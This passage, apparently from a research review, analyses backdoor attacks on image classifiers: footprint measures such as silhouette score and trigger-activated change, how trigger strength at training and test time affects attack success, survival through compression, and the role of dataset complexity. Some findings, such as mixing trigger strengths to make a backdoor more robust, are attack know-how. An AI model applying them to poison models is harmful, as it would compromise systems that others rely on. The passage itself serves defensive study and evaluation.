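The silhouette score measures how clearly two groups of points separate. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other group. The point's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If a poisoned image is on average 2 units from other poisoned images and 4 units from clean ones, its silhouette score is (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. The overall score is the average over all images. It is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, near 0 when they overlap, and negative when images tend to lie closer to the other group than to their own.

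The score thus measures latent separability, the degree to which poisoned and clean images with the same label form distinct groups in feature space. Both triggers leave visible groups, with scores of 0.473 and 0.382, and the blend's groups are somewhat clearer. The scores also depend on the poisoning rate. When Tajalli and colleagues blended the trigger into only 0.3% of the images, the score fell to 0.276, although the attack still succeeded 94.8% of the time.

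They computed the score on a flat map of the features rather than on the features themselves. They made the map with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points close together but involves chance and does not preserve distances. A gap on the map may therefore be wider or narrower in the original feature space.

#### Trigger-activated change

The silhouette score describes where images lie relative to one another. Trigger-activated change instead measures how much the trigger alters each part of the network. A convolutional layer produces a set of maps, one per filter, called channels. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), pass each test image through the network with and without the trigger and average the size of the difference in each channel:

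$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \lVert F_k(x) - F_k(x') \rVert.$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is the map in channel $k$ for a clean image $x$, $x'$ is the same image with the trigger, and $N$ is the number of images. Tajalli and colleagues report the largest value in the last convolutional layer. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) points out that the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons regardless of the image, so it makes sense to average over images. Computing this measure requires the trigger, as does computing the backdoor direction.

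Unlike the backdoor direction, trigger-activated change ignores whether the trigger raises or lowers a channel's activation. If a trigger raises the activation by 3 in one image and lowers it by 3 in another, the trigger-activated change is 3 but the mean shift is zero. A large value therefore shows that the channel responds strongly to the trigger, but not that the response has the same sign in every image.

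The warp's value of 10.7 is about three and a half times the blend's 3.05, although the warp alters the picture much less. Retraining with a different random seed changes this measure by about 17%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A likely reason is WaNet's noise mode, which rewards channels that amplify the tiny difference between the attacker's exact warp and a disturbed one.

Some of the change might occur in any network, since a clean one also responds when the picture changes. The last row of the table corrects for this. For each channel, Tajalli and colleagues divide the trigger-activated change in the backdoored network by that in a clean network trained on the same data. They then multiply the ratio by an estimate of the channel's influence, computed from the weights, and call the result the TAC-UCLC Product, or TUP. If a trigger changes a channel by 6 in the backdoored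 network and 2 in the clean one, the ratio is 3, and an influence of 1.5 gives a TUP of 4.5. The warp's average TUP over channels is still two and a half times the blend's. BadNets, blending, WaNet and BppAttack ranked in the same order by TUP for every random seed and target class they tried.

The influence estimate alone provides little information about either trigger. Its highest value was 6.49 in the network with the blended trigger, 6.33 in the one with the warped trigger and 6.09 in the clean network. These differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, which is about 17% for this measure too.

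### Subgroups by source class

The silhouette score treats all poisoned images as one group, but on the t-SNE map, WaNet's poisoned images form a subgroup for each source class. Warped dogs, for example, lie near other warped dogs.

Tajalli and colleagues report this pattern without giving a cause, but the idea of a common shift suggests one. Without a trigger, the features of dog and ship images already form separate groups. If the trigger only adds the same vector to all of them, the groups move together and stay separate. They merge only if the network also discards information about the source class when the trigger appears. Training in noise mode encourages the network to keep that information, because it must still classify an almost identical dog image with a slightly disturbed warp as a dog. A warp also consists of changes to the object's own edges, so the network cannot detect the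 trigger without processing the object.

Splitting the poisoned images into subgroups lowers their silhouette score even if they are no closer to the clean images on average. Suppose the clean images of the target class lie at 0 on a line and the poisoned images lie at 10. Every poisoned image then scores 1. If half of the poisoned images move to 8 and half to 12, their average distance from the clean images is still 10. But each is now about 2 units from the other poisoned images on average, so the scores fall to (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75 and (12 − 2) / 12 = 0.83. Someone looking only at the score might conclude that the trigger had become harder to find.

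The Class-Specific Davies–Bouldin Index, or CDBI, avoids this by comparing one source class at a time with the clean images of the target class. For source class $p$ it is

$$\frac{S_{\text{clean}} + S_p}{M_p},$$

where $S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_p$ are the average distances of the two groups' members from their own centres, and $M_p$ is the distance between the centres. With spreads of 2 and 1 and centres 5 apart, the index is 0.6. Moving the centres to 3 apart raises it to 1. A higher value therefore means more overlap and a smaller footprint. The final figure is the average over source classes.

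This index reverses the ranking. Lower values mean more distinct groups, and the warp scores 0.641 against the blend's 0.738, so the warp's subgroups are individually more distinct from the clean images. The reversal is tentative, because the two values differ by about 14% and the index itself varies by 12% on CIFAR-10 when the t-SNE map changes. Rankings on t-SNE maps also agree only moderately with rankings on the raw features (correlation 0.52). Another measure, which compares the distributions of triggered and clean features along directions that separate the classes, agrees with the silhouette score that the blend is more distinct, with 2.05 for the blend and 1.83 for the warp. There is good evidence that both triggers leave distinct groups on CIFAR-10, but it does not settle which trigger's groups are more distinct.

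### A faint trigger can leave a large footprint

To see whether such disagreements are typical, Tajalli and colleagues ranked all 76 ResNet-18 networks by each measure and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They set up every measure so that a larger number meant a larger footprint, computed the correlations within each dataset and averaged them.

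| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.69 |
| Features with features | +0.61 |
| Parameters with parameters | +0.50 |
| Image with features | −0.09 |
| Image with parameters | −0.28 |
| Features with parameters | +0.42 |

How much a trigger changes the picture thus gives almost no indication of how much it changes the features. It may have a slight negative correlation with how much the parameters change, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval for the pooled correlation included zero (−0.41 to +0.07) when Tajalli and colleagues accounted for the dependence between networks with the same attack.

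The clearest negative relation is between the total pixel change and the TUP, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47. Part of this relation may come from how the measure is calculated, because a trigger that changes the picture more usually also causes a larger response in the clean network, and dividing by that response lowers the product.

The correlations describe ten attacks and might differ for another ten, because attack designers often tried to hide one particular footprint. BppAttack had the smallest footprints in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. DFBA, which changes a single channel per layer, is nearly invisible by SSIM (0.992) but has a trigger-activated change of 413. The correlations are still strong evidence against judging a trigger by its appearance. Defence results from the same study also varied by attack and method.

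### Failed attacks also look quiet

A backdoor leaves few traces in a network's features if the network never learned it. On ViT-Small, WaNet's attack success rate was only 22%, compared with 98.5% on ResNet-18 and 99.4% on VGG16. Its silhouette score was 0.195, about half the ResNet-18 value, and the distribution-based measure fell from 1.83 to 0.29. These low scores are not evidence that warping is well hidden in transformers, because the attack mostly failed on ViT-Small. The blended trigger succeeded 99% of the time on the same architecture, with a silhouette score of 0.433.

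The failure doesn't show that transformers resist warping. Tajalli and colleagues trained ViT-Small from scratch, and it reached only 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without a backdoor. One of the larger transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, trained on Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, assigned 99.5% of warped images to the target class.

Differences in attack success affect comparisons between architectures. Eight attacks ranked by their feature footprints fell in much the same order on ResNet-18 and VGG16, with a Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.73. The correlation between ResNet-18 and ViT-Small was 0.35, partly because several attacks worked poorly on ViT-Small.

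Failed attacks do not explain why footprints in the image and in the parameters disagree. When Tajalli and colleagues kept only the 61 networks with an attack success rate of at least 60%, the pooled correlation between these footprints became more negative, moving from −0.24 to −0.32. The correlation between footprints in the features and in the parameters fell from +0.35 to +0.29, which suggests that some of it came from failed attacks scoring low on both.

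An attack's success can depend on the random seed, even when the architecture and poisoning rate stay the same. When Tajalli and colleagues used WaNet to poison 5% of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 with five seeds, the attack's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two weakest runs and 8.9 to 9.6 in the others. The success rates of BadNets, blending and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point, so a single training run is a much less reliable guide to WaNet than to the other three attacks.

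## How much can a trigger be weakened or strengthened and still work?

Most of the experiments described so far used the same trigger strength in training and testing. In practice the two can differ, because an attacker can choose a new opacity for each image, and because compressing or resizing an image also alters any trigger in it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of this mismatch in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*.

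They ran seven attacks in thirteen configurations on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they divided into eight classes by facial attributes. The attacks included BadNets, blending in a Hello Kitty image or noise, and WaNet. For each configuration, they typically trained one network at each of nine strengths and tested every network at all nine, which gave 81 attack success rates. The blending opacity ranged from 0.01 to 0.3 and WaNet's strength $s$ from 0.4 to 2.0. The poisoning rate was 5%, or 10% on CelebA, and all the networks except those for MNIST were ResNet-18s.

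### Blending

These are some of the success rates for the Hello Kitty trigger on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Each row is one network.

| Training opacity | Tested at 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 33 | 56 |
| 0.07 | 20 | 79 | 94 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 52 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 12 | 21 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 56 | 100 |

A rate of about 10% means that the trigger has no effect. The rate is apparently not zero because the test images include the target class. The network trained at an opacity of 0.1 assigns 90% of images to the target class when tested at the same opacity. Raising the test opacity to 0.2 increases this share to almost 100%, while lowering the opacity to 0.07 reduces the share to 52%. A trigger with an opacity of 0.1 has no effect on the network trained at 0.3.

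In most of their grids, Lin and colleagues found that a network trained on a weak trigger also responds to stronger ones, which they call generalisation, and that a network trained on a strong trigger often fails to respond to weaker ones, which they call overfitting. Both effects appear in the column for a test opacity of 0.1, where the success rate rises from 16% to 94% as the training opacity increases, then falls to 10%.

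The success rate falls in a fairly regular way as the test opacity decreases. For the five networks trained at an opacity of 0.1 or more, interpolation between the table cells puts the success rate at 50% when the test opacity is between 0.6 and 0.7 of the training opacity.

A trigger works only if it raises the target class's score above the source class's, which may explain why networks trained on fainter triggers respond to fainter triggers at test time. Suppose an image needs 6 extra points, and two networks each learn to add 12 points at their training opacity. If the effect is proportional to opacity, the network trained at 0.3 needs an opacity of 0.15 to add 6 points, while the one trained at 0.1 needs only 0.05. Training on a faint trigger makes the network amplify it, so a strong trigger exceeds the threshold by a wide margin. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that the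 activations of the neurons most involved in a backdoor moved further from those of clean images as the test opacity rose.

Noise follows the same pattern but is harder to learn. At an opacity of 0.07 in both training and testing, the success rate was 13% for noise and 79% for the cartoon. Noise became reliable only once the training opacity reached about 0.1, the value Huang and colleagues and many others use.

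### Warping

WaNet's success on CIFAR-10 declines more gradually.

| Training strength | Tested at 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 | 36 | 48 | 69 | 73 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 94 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 63 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 15 | 26 | 65 | 97 | 100 |

Halving the warp's strength from 2.0 to 1.0 leaves a success rate of 65%, whereas halving the cartoon's opacity from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves 21%. For networks trained at a warp strength of 0.8 or more, the success rate passes 50% at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 times the training strength. A plausible reason is that the first-order rule overstates the effect of large shifts. Once a shift has carried a pixel across an edge, shifting it further barely changes its brightness, so halving a strong warp removes less than half of the change in the picture.

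WaNet's default strength of 0.5 falls between the first two rows, close to the point where the network stops learning the trigger properly. That may help explain why the attack's success varied so much between random seeds in the experiments by Tajalli and colleagues. Most of the tested range is above 0.75, the limit below which Nguyen and Tran consider the warp almost invisible.

On CelebA, a stronger warp was not always more effective. For a network trained at a warp strength of 0.4, the attack success rate was 96% at 0.4, 99% at 0.6, 44% at 1.0, 85% at 1.6 and 64% at 2.0. Lin and colleagues attribute these swings to periodic distortions within an overall upward trend. Resampling could produce such a cycle because a half-pixel shift blurs fine texture, while a shift of exactly one pixel does not.

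### Where the pattern is weaker

Enlarging a patch can also weaken its effect. On CelebA, a network trained on a flower 8 pixels wide responded to that flower 99.8% of the time, but to one 12 pixels wide only 37%. Enlarging the flower changes the colours at each position, whereas raising its opacity only makes the same picture clearer.

With a patch trigger, the pattern held in four other convolutional networks and in two of three vision transformers. SimpleViT was the exception. After training on a fully opaque patch, it still responded to the patch 70% of the time at an opacity of 0.2, compared with 11% for ResNet-18.

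Lin and colleagues also tested physical triggers on real objects, using stickers for the patch and translucent pink plastic sheets for the blend. The attacks worked when the physical trigger was stronger than the digital one used in training and failed when it was weaker. Success rates were lower than with digital triggers.

### Training on mixed strengths

An attacker can overcome part of this weakness by using more than one strength in training. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets' square patch and tested each network at ten opacities from 0.1 to 1.0, taking the lowest success rate as the worst case. The best worst case they list for a single training opacity was 10.61%, which amounts to no response. When half of the poisoned images had a patch at 0.7 and the other half at 0.1, the worst case was 92.77%. (The paper's abstract attributes this figure to a mix of 1.0 and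 0.1, but its detailed results give 66.98% for that mix.)

The improvement is mostly limited to a test opacity of 0.1, the only one at which a network trained only at 0.3 failed. That network already had a success rate of 93% at 0.2 and more than 99% at every higher opacity. Training at 0.1 alone gave a success rate of at most 16% at any test opacity. Presumably the network learns the pattern from the clearer copies, and then learns from the faint ones to respond to weaker versions of it. Lin and colleagues do not report mixing strengths in this way for blended or warping triggers.

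A higher poisoning rate also makes a faint patch easier to learn. With a training opacity of 0.2, increasing the share of poisoned images from 5% to 10% raised the highest success rate at any test opacity from 26% to 98%.

### Testing with one strength only

A defender who finds a few suspicious images in the training data and tests the network with the same pattern at the same strength may miss the backdoor. The network trained on Hello Kitty at an opacity of 0.03 assigns 12% of images to the target class when tested at 0.03, which looks harmless, but 56% when tested at 0.3. Some of the 56% may be ordinary errors on badly faded pictures, since Lin and colleagues show no clean network for comparison, but the result is worth investigating. A test at 0.1 would likewise miss the network trained at 0.3. Defenders should therefore test a range of strengths, including some well above the one in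 the data.

Defences also need to be tested against triggers of different strengths. Lin and colleagues tested RAB, which trains many networks on noisy copies of the data and combines their predictions. RAB cut the attack's success rate by about 80% when the training patch had an opacity of 0.3. With a stronger training patch, strong test patches still succeeded more than 98% of the time. Februus, which tries to clean incoming images, performed poorly when the network was trained with a fully opaque flower as the trigger and tested with the flower at an opacity of about 0.5.

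The trigger strength that is hardest to defend against depends on the defence. Fainter training triggers were harder to filter out of the training data, and fainter test triggers were harder to detect in incoming images, including for the Scale-Up detector. Trigger inversion, by contrast, was less reliable on networks trained with strong patches. It may work better on networks trained with faint triggers because a network that amplifies a faint pattern also responds to many other small changes, which a search can find easily.

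### Triggers the network has never seen

Changing a trigger's opacity leaves its pattern the same, but *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor learned from one trigger also responds to different triggers absent from training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 1% poisoning, the success rate was 99.5% for the training trigger and averaged 97.1% for a family of unseen triggers. The gap between the two rates stayed below ten percentage points in all 75 combinations of dataset, architecture and poisoning rate.

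Having features similar to the training trigger's mattered more than how a new trigger was generated. Random members of a restricted family succeeded 75.0% of the time, and those selected for similar features succeeded 93.5% of the time. Triggers from outside the family succeeded 10.1% of the time, which is about chance.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a distance in feature space. Take the mean features of images with the training trigger, and let $\gamma$ be the target's lead over the next class at that point. If no class's score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the lead shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit. The target class therefore wins for every image whose features lie closer to the mean than

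$$\frac{\gamma}{2L}.$$

With a lead of 12 points and $L = 1.5$, this distance is 4. Any trigger that moves an image's features into that region activates the backdoor, whatever the trigger looks like. The argument gives a sufficient condition and depends on assumptions about the network. Feng and colleagues do not measure $L$.

The training trigger was also designed to generalise to other patterns. Most existing attacks lost more of their success under the same kind of test, so the result may not apply to ordinary blended or warping backdoors. But blocking one known pattern may still leave others that work.

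### Compression, resizing and other ordinary handling

Image software can change a trigger's strength without anyone intending it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, downsizing averages neighbouring pixels, and cropping or flipping moves the pattern.

Position matters most for a patch trigger. *Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) studied a face-recognition network with a square patch blended into the images at an opacity of 0.7. The attack succeeded 89% of the time, and compressing the finished images as JPEGs changed that rate by only about one percentage point. Shifting the patch, shrinking it or covering part of it lowered the rate much more, but the rate stayed at or above 50% when the change was too small to see.

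A defender can exploit this weakness by altering every image before classifying it. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) points out that this requires no knowledge of the trigger, no extra data and no change to the model. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that flipping images left to right, or shrinking them and padding the border, works against BadNets. Flipping fails against a symmetrical trigger because it leaves the trigger in place, but shrinking and padding still moves it. The same experiment includes a "blended" attack, but its trigger is a 3 × 3 square, so the result doesn't show whether these alterations work against a blended cartoon that covers the whole image.

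Whether a blended trigger survives compression and downsizing depends on the picture blended in. A cartoon's broad areas of even colour should survive fairly well, but noise consists entirely of fine detail. Halving an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels also halves the contrast of random noise. In the grid by Lin and colleagues, halving the opacity of noise from 0.2 to 0.1 cut its success from 99.7% to 12%. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents an attack designed to survive JPEG compression, but even with this attack, a noise trigger did poorly at quality settings below 50.

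The evidence on warping is mixed. *Poison Ink* (2021), which proposes a rival attack, describes WaNet as "fragile to data transformations". But WaNet still worked in Nguyen and Tran's phone test, in which the network also classified 98% of the re-photographed clean images correctly. Noise mode may explain some of the fragility, because it trains the network to ignore disturbed versions of the warp, and cropping or resizing could disturb the warp in a similar way. Changing the brightness or contrast should matter less because it doesn't alter the warp's shape.

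Augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of images during training, can make any of these triggers more robust. If the trigger is added before augmentation, the network also learns its flipped and shifted versions, so flipping or cropping an image later is less likely to disable the backdoor.

Ordinary image processing can also activate a backdoor. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses rotation to a particular angle as the trigger, and one of the attacks that Lin and colleagues tested uses JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with compression at quality 80 as its trigger assigned 91% of images saved at quality 70 to the target class.

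## Does a more complex dataset make a classifier more or less sensitive to a trigger?

A classifier's sensitivity to a trigger is how fast the attack success rate rises as the trigger gets stronger or the attacker poisons more images. This sensitivity depends on the dataset as well as the trigger. When the attacker poisons few images, patches and blended triggers tend to work less well on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. Some results for subtler triggers show the opposite, and most comparisons between datasets change several things at once.

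### Four kinds of complexity

"Complex" can refer to the number of classes, the variation within each class, the resolution of the images or the difficulty of the ordinary task.

When a dataset has more classes, a trigger has to raise the target class's score above the scores of more classes, nine on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

The more the images within a class vary, the more other patterns a classifier has to distinguish from the trigger. Photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, while most handwritten sevens share a simple outline. A faint pattern that stands out on every seven may be hard to tell from fur or leaves in some of the dog photographs.

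Resolution changes the relative size of the trigger. A 3 × 3 pixel patch covers 0.9% of a 32 × 32 image, but only 0.02% of a 224 × 224 image. More pixels don't always mean more detail, though, since enlarging a CIFAR-10 image adds no information.

Researchers usually judge the difficulty of the ordinary task by the accuracy of a network without a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues trained clean ResNet-18 networks that reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10, 87.7% on Imagenette, 73.3% on CIFAR-100 and 59.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Imagenette was the second easiest of the four, even though its images were the largest, at 80 × 80 pixels after shrinking.

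### Why complexity could work either way

On a hard task, the trigger may be the easiest feature to learn, because it predicts its label perfectly, whereas telling a maple from an oak takes many subtle cues. The network's evidence for the true class is also weaker than on an easy task, so the trigger often has less evidence to outweigh.

Varied images can also make a faint trigger harder for the classifier to recognize. A filter inside the network that matches the trigger's pattern would also respond to clean images that happen to resemble it, so its response would vary even without a trigger. If the trigger raises the response by 4, and the responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, a threshold halfway between the clean and triggered averages misses about 16% of triggered images. If more varied images raise the standard deviation to 4, it misses about 31%.

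Learning such a filter also takes more examples when the images vary more. Averaging over $n$ images reduces random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so doubling the variation requires four times as many poisoned images for the same precision.

Both arguments can be right. Variation should matter most when the trigger is faint or there are few poisoned images, and much less once the network has many poisoned examples to learn from. We can therefore learn little about either effect from experiments in which almost every attack succeeds.

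### Early results with patches

*TrojanZoo*, the first broad comparison, used small patches and found that seven of the eight attacks tested succeeded less often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, though often by only a point or two. BadNets with a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, 80% transparent, succeeded 72.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on CIFAR-100. *TrojanZoo* attributes the drop to the larger number of classes, which makes it harder to force images from every class into one target.

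CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suit this comparison because they have the same image size and number of training images. However, part of the drop in success rate from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 probably comes from how successes were counted. One attack failed completely and still scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which is about the share of test images in any one class. The test images therefore seem to include the target class. If images from that class always count as successes, BadNets' success rate on the other classes is about 69% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on CIFAR-100, which reduces the gap from 7.9 points to about 5.

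The one attack that did better on CIFAR-100 places its patch at a random position in each image. Its success rate rose from 11.5%, barely above chance, to 23.4%. This is weak evidence that a harder task helps the trigger, but the experiment does not explain why only this attack benefited.

The same comparison includes a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide. There, BadNets succeeded only 11.4% of the time with a patch of 7 × 7 pixels at the same transparency. That patch covers about 0.1% of the image, roughly a ninth of the share covered by the smaller patch on CIFAR-10. A fully opaque patch of 3 × 3 pixels succeeded 90.0% of the time, even though it covers less of the image. The ordinary task was not especially hard either, since a clean network reached 92.4% accuracy. The faintness and relative size of the patch therefore explain the failure better than the content of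 the photographs does.

### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured how readily a model learns a backdoor by introducing the poisoned images gradually. They train the model to minimise

$$L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $w$ is the set of weights, $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the clean training data and $P$ is the poisoned data. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0$ the poisoned images have no influence, and at $\beta = 1$ they count in full.

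The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, which carry the attacker's labels, against $\beta$. A curve that drops steeply near $\beta = 0$ belongs to a model that learns the backdoor easily. The backdoor learning slope turns this steepness into a number between −1 and 1:

$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}\right).$$

The slope is 0 if the loss does not change at first, 0.5 if it falls at a rate of 1, and 0.94 if it falls at a rate of 10.

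Computing the slope doesn't require retraining a simple model many times. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradient (the vector of derivatives with respect to the weights) is zero. A small increase in $\beta$ adds a pull from the poisoned images, and the weights shift until the gradient is zero again. Working out that shift gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}.$$

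Here $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training images, $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient on the triggered test images, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. Stronger regularisation makes $H$ larger, so the same gradient moves the weights less and the curve starts out flatter.

The experiments showed the same. Models learned the backdoor faster when they were weakly regularised, when more of the training images were poisoned, or when the trigger was larger or more visible. Some simple models had settings at which the backdoor failed but accuracy on clean images stayed high.

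These experiments examine the complexity of the model, not of the dataset. Cinà and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but with a different trigger for each. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch on MNIST, an 8 × 8 patch on CIFAR-10 and a pattern over the whole image on Imagenette. The simple models also took raw pixels as input on MNIST but features from a pre-trained network on the other two. Comparing slopes across the three datasets would therefore not separate the effect of dataset complexity from the effects of these other differences.

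The results still suggest an indirect effect of the dataset. A harder task often leads its owner to choose a larger network or to train for longer, and both helped the backdoor on Imagenette:

| Network | Training epochs | Benign accuracy | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% | 88.9% |
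| ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 95.1% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the accuracies are for 5% poisoning. From the first row to the last, benign accuracy rises by about three points, and the attack's success at the lower poisoning rate nearly doubles. Someone with an easier dataset might have stopped at the smaller network.

The slope is much less informative for these deep networks. The formula with $H$ is unstable for them, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope from the change in loss between $\beta = 0$ and a small value of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, all eight slopes lay between 0.9955 and 0.9992, although the success rates ranged from 41.6% to 95.1%. The arctangent maps all steep curves to values just below 1.

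### Trigger size and enlarged images

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023), Abad and colleagues varied the trigger and the dataset on a much larger scale. They trained 11,120 backdoored networks and 60 clean ones, using four architectures, four poisoning rates and five repetitions of each experiment. They tested BadNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with three patch sizes, five positions and three colours. They also tested WaNet and SSBA, an attack whose invisible trigger differs from image to image, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

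They concluded that trigger size affects the attack's success more than the poisoning rate does. Two datasets with the same poisoning rate therefore can't be compared fairly if the trigger covers a different share of the image in each, as in the ImageNet test with patches. The architecture also mattered, and AlexNet, the oldest of the four, was the most resistant.

Two design choices limit what the study by Abad and colleagues can show about dataset complexity. They enlarged all the images, MNIST to 64 pixels, CIFAR-10 to 128 and Tiny ImageNet to 224, so resolution rose with task difficulty, and some of the extra pixels held no new detail. They also adapted pre-trained networks instead of training from scratch, which usually means keeping the early layers fixed. In that case, a faint trigger has an effect only if filters learned from other photographs respond to it.

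### Blending on four datasets

The more recent experiments by Tajalli and colleagues include triggers that spread over the whole image. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained from scratch for 200 epochs. The numbers of poisoned images in this table follow from the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Poisoned images at 0.3% | Patch success at 0.3% | Blend success at 0.3% | Blend success at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
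| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 100% | 94.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150 | 99.8% | 88.6% | 99.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 300 | 94.0% | 84.2% | 99.4% |
| Imagenette | about 28 | 86.7% | 73.5% | 98.9% |

At 5% poisoning, the blended trigger works almost perfectly on every dataset, but at 0.3% its success rate differs by up to 21 points between datasets. The datasets rank in the same order with the patch trigger. This fits the argument that complexity matters mainly when the network has few poisoned images to learn from.

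The order of the datasets does not match the difficulty of ordinary classification. Imagenette has the lowest success rates but the second-highest clean accuracy, well above CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The order does not match the number of classes either, since Imagenette has only ten. Resolution does increase down the table (except that the two CIFAR datasets are tied), which might suggest that larger images protect a network.

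A simpler explanation for the Imagenette result is that the network has fewer poisoned images to learn from. At the same poisoning rate of 0.3%, CIFAR-10 has 150 blended images and Imagenette has about 28. Over 200 epochs, a network trains on blended images about 30,000 times with CIFAR-10 and fewer than 6,000 times with Imagenette. The 28 images also show far fewer backgrounds, which makes it harder to learn what the images have in common.

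On Imagenette, blending succeeded 73.5% of the time with about 28 poisoned images and 98.9% with about 475 (5% poisoning). For 150 images, a straight line between these results, on a logarithmic scale of image numbers, gives about 89%, and an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100% gives about 96%. The CIFAR-10 result for 150 images, 94.8%, lies between these rough estimates, so Imagenette may be no less sensitive than CIFAR-10. Only a run with the same number of poisoned images in both datasets could settle this.

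CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 don't have this problem. Both networks learned from 150 blended images of the same size, and the blend changed the pixels by nearly the same amount in each. The success rate was still 6.2 points lower on CIFAR-100. The way of counting probably can't explain this gap, because several failed attacks on Imagenette score below 2% in these experiments and would score about 10% if the test images included the target class. The lower success rate on CIFAR-100 agrees with the earlier result for patches.

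Tiny ImageNet adds some support for the idea that a more complex dataset makes a classifier less sensitive to a trigger. The attack succeeded slightly less often on the Tiny ImageNet network than on the CIFAR-100 network, even though the Tiny ImageNet network learned from twice as many blended images. But the Tiny ImageNet images were also twice as wide, so the datasets differ in more than their number of classes.

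The lower success on CIFAR-100 is more striking because its classes are so small. The 150 poisoned images make up about 3% of the images labelled with the target class on CIFAR-10, but about 23% on CIFAR-100, where a class has only 500 images. If a network learns easy cues to the target class, it should rely on the trigger more on CIFAR-100, but the larger share of poisoned images evidently did not make up for whatever made the trigger harder to learn or less effective.

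Tajalli and colleagues trained each network in the table only once. Retraining on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning hardly changed the blend's success rate, but rates near 100% leave little room for variation. At 0.3% poisoning, some of the difference between CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet might be due to chance.

#### Success and separation in feature space

A dataset on which the trigger works less well does not necessarily have less distinct groups of poisoned images. The silhouette scores for blending, which measure how clearly poisoned and clean images separate on a map of the features, change order with the poisoning rate:

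| Dataset | Blend, 5% poisoned | Blend, 0.3% poisoned | Warp, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.473 | 0.276 | 0.382 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.435 | 0.379 | 0.492 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.339 | 0.423 | 0.342 |
| Imagenette | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.557 |

At 0.3%, the blend has a higher score on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 but a lower success rate. On Imagenette at 5%, the blend's score is almost zero, although the attack succeeds 98.9% of the time. The warp has its highest score on the same dataset.

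The blend may still change the features despite the near-zero score. The measure that compares triggered and clean features along directions that separate the classes is 1.60 for the blend on Imagenette, higher than on CIFAR-100 (1.27) or Tiny ImageNet (1.34). The t-SNE map may fail to show the separation.

The size of the network's internal response is also a poor measure of sensitivity. Trigger-activated change for the blend trigger at 5% poisoning is 3.05 on CIFAR-10 and 23.87 on Tiny ImageNet. Activations have very different scales in networks trained on different datasets, so the larger number does not show that the Tiny ImageNet network is more sensitive.

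### Subtle triggers give a different picture

The warping results are harder to compare because Tajalli and colleagues did not use the same low poisoning rate everywhere. On CIFAR-10 they raised it to 2% for WaNet and BppAttack because networks struggle to learn such faint triggers from few examples.

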